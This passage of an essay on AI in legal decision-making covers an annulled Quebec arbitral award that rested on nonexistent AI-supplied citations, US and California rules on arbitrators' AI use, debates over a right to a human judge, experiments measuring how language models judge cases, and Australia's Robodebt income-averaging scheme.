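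Their second argument succeeded. A court can annul an award if the arbitrator didn't follow the applicable arbitration procedure, and they argued that Jeanniot had broken it by letting AI make part of the decision. As evidence, they pointed to the sources he had relied on, which were an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the earlier award didn't exist. The closest real match was a tribunal decision about a 30-day deadline in the Labour Code, but Jeanniot had cited his source for a 30-day deadline in a contract.

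Jeanniot cited only these five authorities to support his own reasoning. The health authority objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan held that the ordinary civil standard applied, so AI use only had to be more likely than not.

To annul the award, the court had to find a significant breach, then weigh its nature and its effects on the integrity of the process and on the award. Sheehan thought the breach was serious because the parties had chosen this arbitrator, writing reasons helps an arbitrator decide well, and arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret. He also thought parties would lose confidence in arbitration if courts let such awards stand.

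The health authority pointed to Federal Court decisions that had tolerated Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Sheehan replied that the evidence in those cases showed an officer had made the decision. Chinook rearranges information and contains no AI, so using it is the lightest form of delegation, in which software organises the file. Sheehan also accepted that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks, translators and notes prepared by the parties' lawyers, provided the arbitrators keep control of the reasons.

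### Using AI or failing to judge

Jeanniot gave *Global Arbitration Review* a different account, according to Mayer Brown. He said he wrote the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, without meaning to change the substance, and trusted the results without checking them. If that is right, the software supplied support for a decision he had already made. Sheehan's finding that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result was an inference from the citations.

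The annulment can be defended even if Jeanniot's account is true. Quebec's Court of Appeal had observed years earlier that people who judge often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. If an arbitrator decides first and later collects authorities without reading them, they can't change his mind.

Reading real authorities might have changed at least Jeanniot's reasoning. Jeanniot treated the 90-day limit as a valid contractual forfeiture, a clause that ends the right to claim. Sheehan thought it settled that forfeiture has to come from legislation and held that this deadline was not a forfeiture. However, the Court of Appeal had upheld a contract that required a builder to give notice of a claim within 120 days, so an arbitrator could have reached Jeanniot's result with sounder reasoning. Another arbitrator had already decided the same question the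 other way. The outcome was uncertain enough for Sheehan to conclude that the breach had probably affected it significantly.

If Jeanniot had misread five real cases, his award would almost certainly have stood, since Quebec courts don't correct an arbitrator's errors of law. Sheehan's reasoning about third parties would have applied equally if a student assistant had invented the cases and Jeanniot had signed the award without checking them. The fault was therefore adopting someone else's reasons without examining them. AI made that easier, but using it was not itself the breach. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* interprets the case similarly and argues that the award would have survived the use of AI if Jeanniot had checked the sources himself.

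The rule is also much better at catching careless delegation than complete delegation. Jeanniot was caught because his tool invented cases. An arbitrator who let a better model decide the whole dispute, and got five real precedents from it, would have delegated far more but left much less evidence. As models invent fewer cases, courts will need another way to find out who decided, such as a record of the prompts and drafts. Demanding that record would be awkward, because the secrecy of deliberations, one of Sheehan's reasons against delegation, also protects an arbitrator from having to produce it.

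Courts in other countries could reach the same result on different grounds. Mayer Brown notes that an English court would ask whether the irregularity caused substantial injustice, so an award might survive if the result would have been the same without the false citations. French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, so the parties couldn't make software the arbitrator by agreement. In Quebec, the breach was a departure from the procedure the parties had chosen, so two companies that knowingly agree to an AI-drafted award have a good answer to that objection.

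### Why LaPaglia got no answer

A year earlier, an American consumer named John LaPaglia had made a similar argument. He lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam game store, and in April 2025 he petitioned a federal court in California to cancel the award. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the arbitrator issued the 29-page award only 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia said the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. The award also contained factual claims that LaPaglia said were nowhere in the record, including some about the game platform Roblox and Chinese competition.

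This was weaker evidence than Osman's citation that led to the wrong case, which anyone can check. People write quickly before holidays, and a human arbitrator who knows something about video games might mention Roblox without any help. LaPaglia also relied on ChatGPT's opinion that the award was probably AI-generated. A chatbot's guess about who wrote a text is poor evidence, which is one reason The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) called the claim "iffy".

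The court dismissed LaPaglia's petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without weighing any of this, so the case doesn't settle whether an arbitrator may use AI. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over such petitions. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that LaPaglia needed either a question of federal law or a dispute between citizens of different states over a large enough sum. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Badgerow v. Walters* stopped judges from looking past the petition to the underlying dispute to find a federal question, and the sum was below the $75,000 threshold.

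Even if the court had jurisdiction, LaPaglia would have faced a hard test. The Act lets a court cancel an award for corruption or fraud, for evident partiality, for misconduct such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that parties can't add to these grounds by contract. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), it held that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stands, even if it is a bad one, as long as the arbitrator was even arguably interpreting the contract.

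American law is this strict because the parties agreed to accept an arbitrator's judgment in place of a court's. If judges could reopen the reasoning, arbitration would often become an expensive first stage of a lawsuit. A challenger who finds invented cases in an award therefore has to present them as something other than a legal mistake. LaPaglia pleaded misconduct and excess of powers, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced" his role. A similar argument succeeded in Quebec, but no American court ruled on LaPaglia's. The American approach also gives arbitrators a reason to explain less, because the losing side can't check citations in an award that has none.

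### What California enacted, and what it left out

California has since passed a law, SB 574, that forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on September 30, 2026, after the Assembly passed it 75 to 0. It sets no start date and has no urgency clause, so by California's default rule it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

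The disclosure duty would probably have spared Osman a lawsuit. If Jeanniot had sent the parties his five extra authorities before issuing the award, a lawyer on either side could have looked them up within an hour. The duty is also easier to comply with than the ban on delegation, because an arbitrator knows whether a citation came from the file or from a chatbot.

The ban's reach is much less clear. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator analyses the issues and drafts an award for a human to revise and sign. The ban may cover this, because weighing evidence and applying the contract to it look like parts of a decision-making process, and the act has no exception for parties who consent. One could argue in response that the human still makes every decision and the software only produces a proposal. Daily Journal expected an earlier version of the bill, with the same core ban,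 to make the service "virtually unusable" in California. The association opposed the bill unless amended, warning that it might impede responsible innovation.

Lawmakers removed several provisions that would have made the ban clearer or stronger. The June version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), barred arbitrators from letting AI replace their independent analysis of the facts, law and evidence. It also barred them from assuming that a source existed when the tool couldn't give a checkable citation, a mistake close to what went wrong in Quebec. The committee thought many of these provisions just restated the ban on delegation. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that lawmakers also removed a duty to take responsibility for the whole award.

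The most important deletion from the June version was a requirement that judges disclose whether they, or anyone helping them, had relied on generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling. The signed act instead directs the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard in public. Under that standard, judges should verify AI material and consider disclosing its use when they create content for the public. Lawyers must disclose AI use for every document they submit to a court, so a Californian may learn that AI helped write the other side's brief but not that it helped write the ruling. Los Angeles County's Superior Court is already testing an AI clerk for judges, built by a company called Learned Hand on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

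### Rules for judges, and who can enforce them

Canada's guidance to judges is firmer. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which Sheehan quoted, make judges solely responsible for their decisions and bar them from delegating the power to decide to an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". The council's objection is about who holds the office, so it would still apply if a program made fewer mistakes than a judge.

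Guidelines don't help a litigant who can't enforce them, and suing the judge won't work in the United States, where judges are immune from suits over their judicial acts. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued the Nevada judge Mari Parlade over rulings on motions in his family court case. Berman (2026) reports in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that Phillips alleged Parlade had relied wholly on AI, "without any discretionary human thought". He argued that a ruling made that way wasn't a judicial act, so immunity didn't cover it.

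A federal court dismissed the case on August 12, 2026, because ruling on motions is a judicial act and the judge had done it in her official capacity. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court decided whether an Indiana judge was immune by asking whether judges normally perform the act and whether the parties had dealt with him as a judge. It protected him, although he had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl at her mother's request, without a hearing. If approving the sterilisation was a judicial act, ruling on a motion with a chatbot's help surely is too.

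Phillips never proved his allegation, and FindLaw describes the ruling as narrow. Immunity from being sued doesn't make an act lawful. The remedy for a bad ruling is normally an appeal, where the higher court reads the reasons but seldom learns who wrote them. Sheehan himself noted that an appeal court might uphold a correct decision despite a breach like Jeanniot's. That would be sensible if the aim is to correct results, but breaking the rule against delegation would then have few consequences in the ordinary courts.

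### Is there a right to a human judge?

These rules mostly protect the choice of decision-maker in a statute or contract by requiring the person it names to decide the case. They give no reason why a legislature shouldn't name a machine instead. Scholars began debating that question before language models could draft a usable judgment, and much of the debate is about whether a good judge needs anything beyond good reasons and good results.

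In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh imagines a program whose opinions regularly beat those of human judges in writing contests. He would in principle accept the program as a judge if evaluators who don't know which opinions the program wrote find them at least as persuasive as the human judges' opinions, and if its owners can protect it from hacking. He sees no reason to treat law differently from medicine, where people don't refuse an accurate diagnosis because the machine that made it lacks human judgment.

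This is testable, which is a great strength, but persuasiveness is a risky measure. Jeanniot's award may have looked persuasive until somebody searched for the cases it cited. A fair contest would have to give the evaluators the authorities and the whole file, because an opinion contains only the evidence its author chose to mention. An opinion that never mentions Petrie's payslip can be well written and still be wrong about her hours.

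Richard Re, another law professor, raises a different objection, which Sheehan quotes. People usually think a ruling has full authority only if the court that made it has justified it adequately, even if a party or a commentator could do so. This is a strong objection to a judge who signs a model's reasons without reading them, because the reasons the court gives are then not the ones that led the judge to the ruling. It is a weaker objection to Volokh's robot, which would itself be the court and would give its own reasons, if a program can have reasons.

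Empathy, which many people would say a judge also needs, is a reason to prefer human judges mainly where the law leaves room for it. Sheehan objects that software follows programmed logic to a predetermined result, which is incompatible with discretion. That describes a decision tree like the one in British Columbia's questionnaire better than a language model, which can write at length about hardship and mercy. Whether the judge must also feel something depends on the case. Petrie needs someone to read her payslip correctly, while a parent fighting for custody may need someone who understands what losing a child is like, if only to notice which facts matter. Sympathy can also mislead, as Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with professional judges suggests.

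Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman worry that AI will leave less room for discretion and moral judgment. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), they contrast "equitable justice", which relies on both, with "codified justice", which prizes standard rules. Because AI is cheap and at least appears impartial, they expect its spread to shift people's values towards codified justice, which would in turn increase demand for AI. Volokh's contest can't detect such a change, because the evaluators' idea of a good opinion would be changing too. Re and Solow-Niederman also see problems with dividing the work between human and AI judges, and they put more hope in government shaping the market for these tools. Their prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that the change would be bad. A tenant who keeps losing because a judge indulges landlords might welcome more codified justice.

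The argument from moral responsibility is that only someone who can be blamed for getting it wrong should impose a serious loss on a person. This is clearly a strong argument in sentencing, where a court condemns the offender as well as deciding the case. But human judges answer for their mistakes less than the argument suggests. Judge Parlade couldn't be sued whatever she had done with the motions, and Sheehan's order against Jeanniot's award only sent the parties to find another arbitrator. A government that adopted an AI judge could be accountable in Bovens's sense without a human deciding every case, though officials could easily blame the supplier.

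Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a reason to keep human judges that doesn't depend on how well humans judge. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A judge who sends someone to prison could, in principle, be tried one day too, but a machine could not, however accurate it became. The argument suits a criminal jury much better than a dispute over a construction company's unpaid invoice. Even in court the reversal is often theoretical, since few judges will ever need a disability benefit to pay the rent. And if a machine did make fewer errors, insisting on a human would mean more people were wrongly convicted or had claims wrongly refused. Those people might not think it was worth it to have a judge who could be judged in turn.

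In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. He argues that none of four possible foundations supports one: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to third parties. Human officials also make errors and rely on generalisations. Huq would instead limit machines to tasks they are technically able to do and give people an enforceable right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination addressed in how the system is built and tested.

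Huq was writing mainly about predictive tools, and a court could examine whether such a tool meets the standard he proposes. That standard might still do little for an individual. The program that scored Petrie's claim could refuse it even if it were perfectly calibrated, and an audit would find nothing wrong. She needs a person or system that will consider the payslip and can change the answer, and neither calibration nor a human signature guarantees that.

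## How well do language models judge?

Volokh's writing contest and Huq's "well-calibrated machine decision" both depend on being able to measure how well a machine judges. This is hard because people often go to court over questions with no agreed answer, so researchers use four partial substitutes for an answer key.

One measure of how well a model judges is how often it agrees with human judges. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court data, and it correctly predicted the outcome of 82% of cases in the term that began in October 2024. This is impressive forecasting, but the model learned the justices' personalities and preferences along with the law they applied, and a model that copied a judge's prejudices would also score well on this measure.

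Researchers can also write a case in which the law clearly favours one side and count how often the model follows the law. To test consistency, they can run the same case repeatedly or change details that carry no information. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes ten identical runs, ten more with a random 64-character string added to the instructions, and a check that swaps the order of the two sides' arguments. Researchers can also change a fact that should not matter, such as how likeable the defendant is, and see whether the decision changes.

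A bad judge can pass some of these tests. For example, a program that refused every benefit claim would be consistent, and the claimant's personality would not affect its decisions. The best-known experiments therefore vary both the law and the irrelevant facts.

### A general, a precedent and some remorse

In *Judge AI* (2026, first circulated in January 2025), Posner and Saran tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal adapted from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes by supporting another army. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Some versions of the case file included an earlier ruling that this proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and others included a ruling that it was required. The researchers also described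 the general either as a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or as an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal.

Spamann and Klöhn had already given this case to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Posner and Saran ran it through GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each version. These are the shares that upheld the conviction:

| Precedent supports | General | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
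|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Remorseful | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unrepentant | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Remorseful | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unrepentant | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were much more lenient toward the remorseful general than toward the other defendant when precedent supported conviction, while GPT-4o treated the two almost the same. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning it follows the law and ignores everything else. But its formalism was fairly mild, since it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when precedent supported reversal, and the students responded to precedent more strongly. Oddly, the judges upheld the remorseful general's conviction twice as often when precedent was against it, but with so few judges per version of the case, that could easily be chance.

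GPT-4o's reasons always supported its result. Three of the judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of what they decided, but they had only an hour and no clerks.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. Telling it that real judges are influenced by sympathy didn't make it treat the two generals differently, but asking it to take the role of a legal scholar and assess the ruling did. The file was the same, so the role a developer gives the model can affect which facts influence its answer.

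Posner and Saran then repeated the experiment with other settings of GPT-4o and with six newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Twelve of the fourteen repeats came out closer to the students than to the judges. However, Meta's Llama 4 Scout was swayed towards the sympathetic general, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him in one setting. They suggest that GPT-4o had missed the subtle cues because it received summaries of the longest documents. But by their own account, the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so the models themselves may simply differ.

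### A rule in Wyoming and a standard in South Dakota

Few judges hear war crimes appeals, so Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a car accident. Beatrice Parker is badly hurt while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. In the experiment, Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

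In half of the versions, the case is in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. This is a rule, so the judge only needs to know the place to reach the answer. In the other half, the case is in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. This is a standard, so the judge has to weigh several considerations. The experimenters treated the state where both people lived at the time as the right answer, and arranged the facts so that the accident always happened in the other state.

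GPT-5, tested in 2025, gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment gave it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (92%), GPT-4o (90%), o4-mini (79%), Llama 4 Maverick (75%), and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 (both 50%). None of the models favoured the more sympathetic party.

The 52% figure probably understates how well the judges did. Of the 61 judges, 48 were given South Dakota's standard, and 22 of them gave the expected answer. Of the 13 given Wyoming's rule, 10 did. Spamann and Klerman (2023) report in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident instead. Posner and Saran doubt that this was always wrong, because South Dakota's standard lists the place of injury among the factors to consider. A judge who counted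 the links to Kansas and chose Kansas law may have been using the discretion the standard allows.

Many of the judges made plain mistakes, however. In 14 of the 26 unexpected South Dakota decisions, the judge thought the two people lived in different states, usually because the driver had moved after the crash. Under the law, what matters is where they lived at the time of the crash.

GPT-5's perfect score also shows less than it seems to. The 200 runs were 25 attempts at each of eight versions of one case, so they can't give an error rate for cases in general. The file included an earlier judge's findings of fact, so GPT-5 didn't have to establish the facts itself. Joan Petrie's benefit claim depends on whether her payslip or her employer's payroll record is right, and a model could apply the law perfectly in Parker's case without being good at deciding which record to believe.

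### When strictness helps and when it hurts

When the law sets a rule, following it strictly is usually a merit. Petrie's 16-hour limit is such a rule, and she would gain nothing from an officer who refuses claimants he finds lazy. Bending a rule to help one person can also hurt another. Two judges in the Wyoming versions avoided the Kansas cap by invoking a public policy exception. That gave Parker full compensation, but her friend would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself.

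A standard, unlike a rule, requires judgment in each case. Suppose the agency can accept a late claim if the claimant had a "good reason". Lawmakers use phrases like that because they can't list every good reason in advance. A model that accepted every hospital letter and rejected every other excuse would be very consistent, but it would have replaced the standard with a rule that nobody enacted. In all 100 of its South Dakota runs, GPT-5 chose the state where both people lived. If the law there allows more than one answer, that uniformity could be a defect.

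GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer every time under South Dakota's standard and never under Wyoming's rule. It seems to have applied the law of the shared home state regardless of its instructions. It would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the South Dakota versions.

Posner has a broader objection to formalist machines. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* *Judge AI* treats GPT-4o's resemblance to the students as strong evidence that it judged worse than the professionals. This isn't very convincing, because students could be worse than judges at most of the job and still be better at following a precedent, which is what the experiment tested. Experience may teach judges when a rule would cause injustice, or that they can ignore the rule without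 consequences.

His point about training is stronger. Language models learn from opinions in which judges explain their decisions in official legal terms. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons, though it apparently affected their votes. If judges sometimes bend a rule for good reasons and don't write those reasons down, a model has little chance to learn when to do the same.

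### Asking the same question twenty times

The Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, from the bench after he settled a custody question with a coin toss. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found a similar arbitrariness in language models, which can give different answers to the same legal question. They took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one and had a model summarise each in five paragraphs. They then asked three models which side should win, repeating each question 20 times in identical words with the models' adjustable randomness set to zero.

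A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Among versions from late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was unstable on 14 of 50, though its randomness couldn't be turned down. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the model had weighed the arguments.

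These cases were chosen to be hard, so the figures would probably be lower for routine claims. The instability still matters, because a litigant gets one answer and can't see the other nineteen. Judges might also split on such cases, but a judge has to defend one answer in public. Posner said of close calls in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models are more consistent, though mostly on other tasks. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reworded ten moral dilemmas for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine dilemmas. In another ten cases, only a person's demographic details changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict in three of them when it answered instantly and in one when it reasoned first. With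 so few cases, these results are rough estimates, and they don't show which groups the models treated more harshly.

*JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models that grade other models' work. On all four tasks, rewording the instructions changed more verdicts than repeating them unchanged. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a model can become more consistent when a question is repeated but less consistent when it is reworded, so an agency needs to test both.

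A model that answers consistently can still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 30 contract questions twelve times each and got 21 of them right every time. The researchers warn that repeating a wrong answer raises a model's consistency score. Parties may also write their submissions to sway the model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how easily models are swayed by giving 20 model set-ups opposing arguments from advocate models of differing ability.

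None of these experiments covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released. The older models' failures are therefore weak evidence about what the best models can do now, but they show what to test for.

### How a model can be 95% right and still fail a group

Suppose Petrie's agency tests a model on 1,000 claims that careful human judges have already decided. In 40 of them, the employer recorded holiday pay as hours, as Petrie's did. The judges read the payslips and awarded the benefit in all 40, but the model relies on the payroll record and refuses them all. In the other 960 claims, it disagrees with the judges only ten times.

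| | Claims | Model agrees with judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday pay recorded as hours | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| All other claims | 960 | 950 | 99% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A second model that made its 50 errors at random would also score 95%, but it would wrongly refuse only about two of the 40. The agency can't distinguish the two models by their total scores. It has to break the results down by group, which requires someone to suspect that holiday pay matters.

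Rare groups are even harder to find. If one claim in 200 involved holiday pay, a random test of 200 claims would have more than a one-in-three chance of including no such claims. If the human judges had also trusted the payroll record, the model's agreement with them would rise to 99%, but no claimant would be better off.

### One model makes the same mistake everywhere

Human judges make many mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a well-known study in which favourable parole rulings became rarer as a session went on, then became more common again after the judges' meal breaks. Critics replied that the order of the cases wasn't random. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order in which judges receive evidence can also sway them. Influences like these affect different claimants on different days.

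When one model decides every case, its errors tend to occur together. Suppose 400 people a year have Petrie's problem. If many officers decide their claims, and each claim independently has a one-in-five chance of being misread, about 80 people will wrongly lose. If one model instead decides all the claims, there may be a one-in-five chance that it misreads every record of this kind, and otherwise it misreads none. The expected number of wrong refusals is still 80, but the actual number will be either 0 or 400.

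A mistake the model makes in every case is also harder to notice. If two of Petrie's colleagues have the same payslip but different officers decide their cases, one may win and the other lose, and they can spot the inconsistency by comparing letters. If the model decides both cases, both lose, and the letters show no inconsistency. Asking the model again probably won't help either, because it is likely to misread the record again.

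Using a second company's model may help less than it seems. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, the three main models agreed with the real court 46–54% of the time but with each other 70–79% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, two models that were each right about half the time would agree with each other only about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may agree more often because their training was similar or because the summaries favoured one side.

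On other questions, the answer depends almost entirely on the model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment that asked five models whether someone should break a contract for a better deal if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice rather than deciding cases, but both were highly consistent. A court that picked either one would settle a disputed question for everyone who came before it, perhaps without realising.

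Human errors can be correlated too. Most of the judges who misapplied South Dakota's standard made the same mistake about where the driver lived, and GPT-4o made that mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers.

The best reply to the worry about correlated error is that a single system is easier to test and correct. An agency could change the holiday pay entry in a thousand files and run them all through the system overnight, which it could never ask of its officers. If it found a mistake, it could fix the program, rerun the old claims and write to everyone it had wrongly refused. Retraining a hundred officers would take longer and produce less consistent results. Caputo adds that an agency can reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so oversight need not grow as fast as the number of cases. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and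 that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly.

This is a good argument for testing, but it applies only to mistakes that someone thinks to look for, and only until the system changes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* reports that changing how the answers were requested led one small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, to correct nine of its 90 answers and get three wrong that had been right. Caputo would require a new public process when an update amounts to changing the rule the system applies. Even an apparent upgrade can do that. If an agency had moved from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-4.1, its system's score on Parker's accident would have fallen from 90% to 50%, and the system would have decided every Wyoming case wrongly.

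## What went wrong when welfare agencies automated their decisions?

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used software to look for welfare recipients who had earned more than they declared, then demanded money back from them. The scheme used no AI, and its arithmetic was correct. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

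Agencies in Michigan, the Netherlands and Arkansas also harmed people with automated systems, but the causes differed. Programming errors caused much of the harm in Arkansas. In the other cases, most of the harm would have occurred even if the software had worked exactly as intended, because the law or the managers had set it the wrong task.

### From a tax record to a debt

Centrelink, the agency that pays most Australian benefits, calculates working-age payments by the fortnight. Recipients report what they earned each fortnight, and the payment shrinks as their earnings grow. The tax office has records of how much an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year, but not how much the person earned each fortnight.

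Justice Beach (2026) describes how Robodebt filled that gap in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The software assumed that a person's income was spread evenly across the fortnights, a practice called income averaging, and compared the averaged figure with the earnings the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, told the person to explain the difference. Anyone who didn't explain it well enough got a debt. The department collected these debts by cutting later benefits, taking money from tax refunds and bank accounts, and using private debt collectors.

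Matching the two sets of records was reasonable. If a man tells Centrelink he earned nothing all year and his employer tells the tax office it paid him $26,000, an official has good reason to look into it. Some matches led to debts backed by proper evidence. Of the roughly 648,000 members of the class action against the scheme, about 202,000 had debts that the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar records.

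Before Robodebt, officers investigated matches by hand and got through about 20,000 cases a year. The automated scheme reportedly reached 20,000 a week, largely by leaving out the investigation.

### How correct arithmetic produces a false debt

Suppose a bricklayer earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing. Under a simplified version of the rules, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100. He truthfully reports zero earnings and receives the full $500 each fortnight.

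The tax office has only his total income for the year, 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. Dividing that by 26 fortnights gives an average of $1,000. If he had really earned that much in each fortnight he was on benefit, his payment should have fallen by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 each time.

| | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
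| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |

The bricklayer received $6,500 and was entitled to all of it. The software would calculate a debt of $450 × 13 = $5,850.

The only error is assuming that he earned the same amount every fortnight. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who did earn $1,000 every fortnight, but people on benefits are less likely than most to have steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later Royal Commission, points out on the website Austaxpolicy that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the tax year doesn't match the academic year.

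Averaging can also produce errors in a recipient's favour. A woman who stays on benefit all year and earns $200 in each of 13 fortnights should lose $50 of benefit in each of them, or $650 in total. Averaged over the year, her earnings are $100 a fortnight, too low to reduce her benefit. If she had failed to report them, averaging would have hidden a real overpayment. These errors didn't offset the ones against recipients, because the scheme was built to find debts and acted only on errors that made recipients appear to owe money.

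Testing the program against its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the specification called for averaging income. Officials needed to compare a sample of its debts with real payslips. The Federal Court thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers, even without such a sample, that many recipients worked casually or for part of the year, and that averaging could show overpayments they had never received.

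### A letter with the burden of proof reversed

A creditor normally has to prove a debt, but under Robodebt the department could assume one existed unless the recipient proved otherwise. The bricklayer would have had to show in which fortnights he earned his $26,000, perhaps several years later and after his employer had closed.

It was arguably reasonable to ask him. He knows when he worked, the law required him to report his earnings, and he might be able to settle the question with one payslip faster than an official could. Tax authorities routinely ask people to explain discrepancies. The trouble began when the department treated a missing or inadequate answer as evidence that he had earned exactly $1,000 in every fortnight. A person may fail to answer because he has moved house, is ill, doesn't understand the letter or can't get through on the phone, and none of these shows what he earned.

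The department also had legal power to ask employers for pay records. According to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), the department did nothing to investigate discrepancies before demanding explanations. The Commission thought some people had undoubtedly paid money they didn't owe because they weren't in a position, "practically or psychologically", to disprove the debt.

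When recipients have to prove they owe nothing, the number of false debts depends on their circumstances. Suppose 1,000 people who owe nothing receive letters. If 900 can find their payslips, 100 get false debts. If only 500 can, 500 get false debts, even though the software and the data are the same. Fewer people are likely to find their payslips in a group where more are sick, poor or homeless. The department could also mistake false debts for real ones, because its figures don't distinguish a person who gives up and pays from one who owed the money.

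The 2021 court declarations made a debt decision invalid if the government had relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount each fortnight. They did not rule out using an average when there was independent reason to think the average was accurate.

### Tribunal defeats that changed nothing

Someone who disputed a Robodebt could ask the department for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could make a fresh decision. The tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. A person who won there could get the debt removed, but the department kept averaging other people's income.

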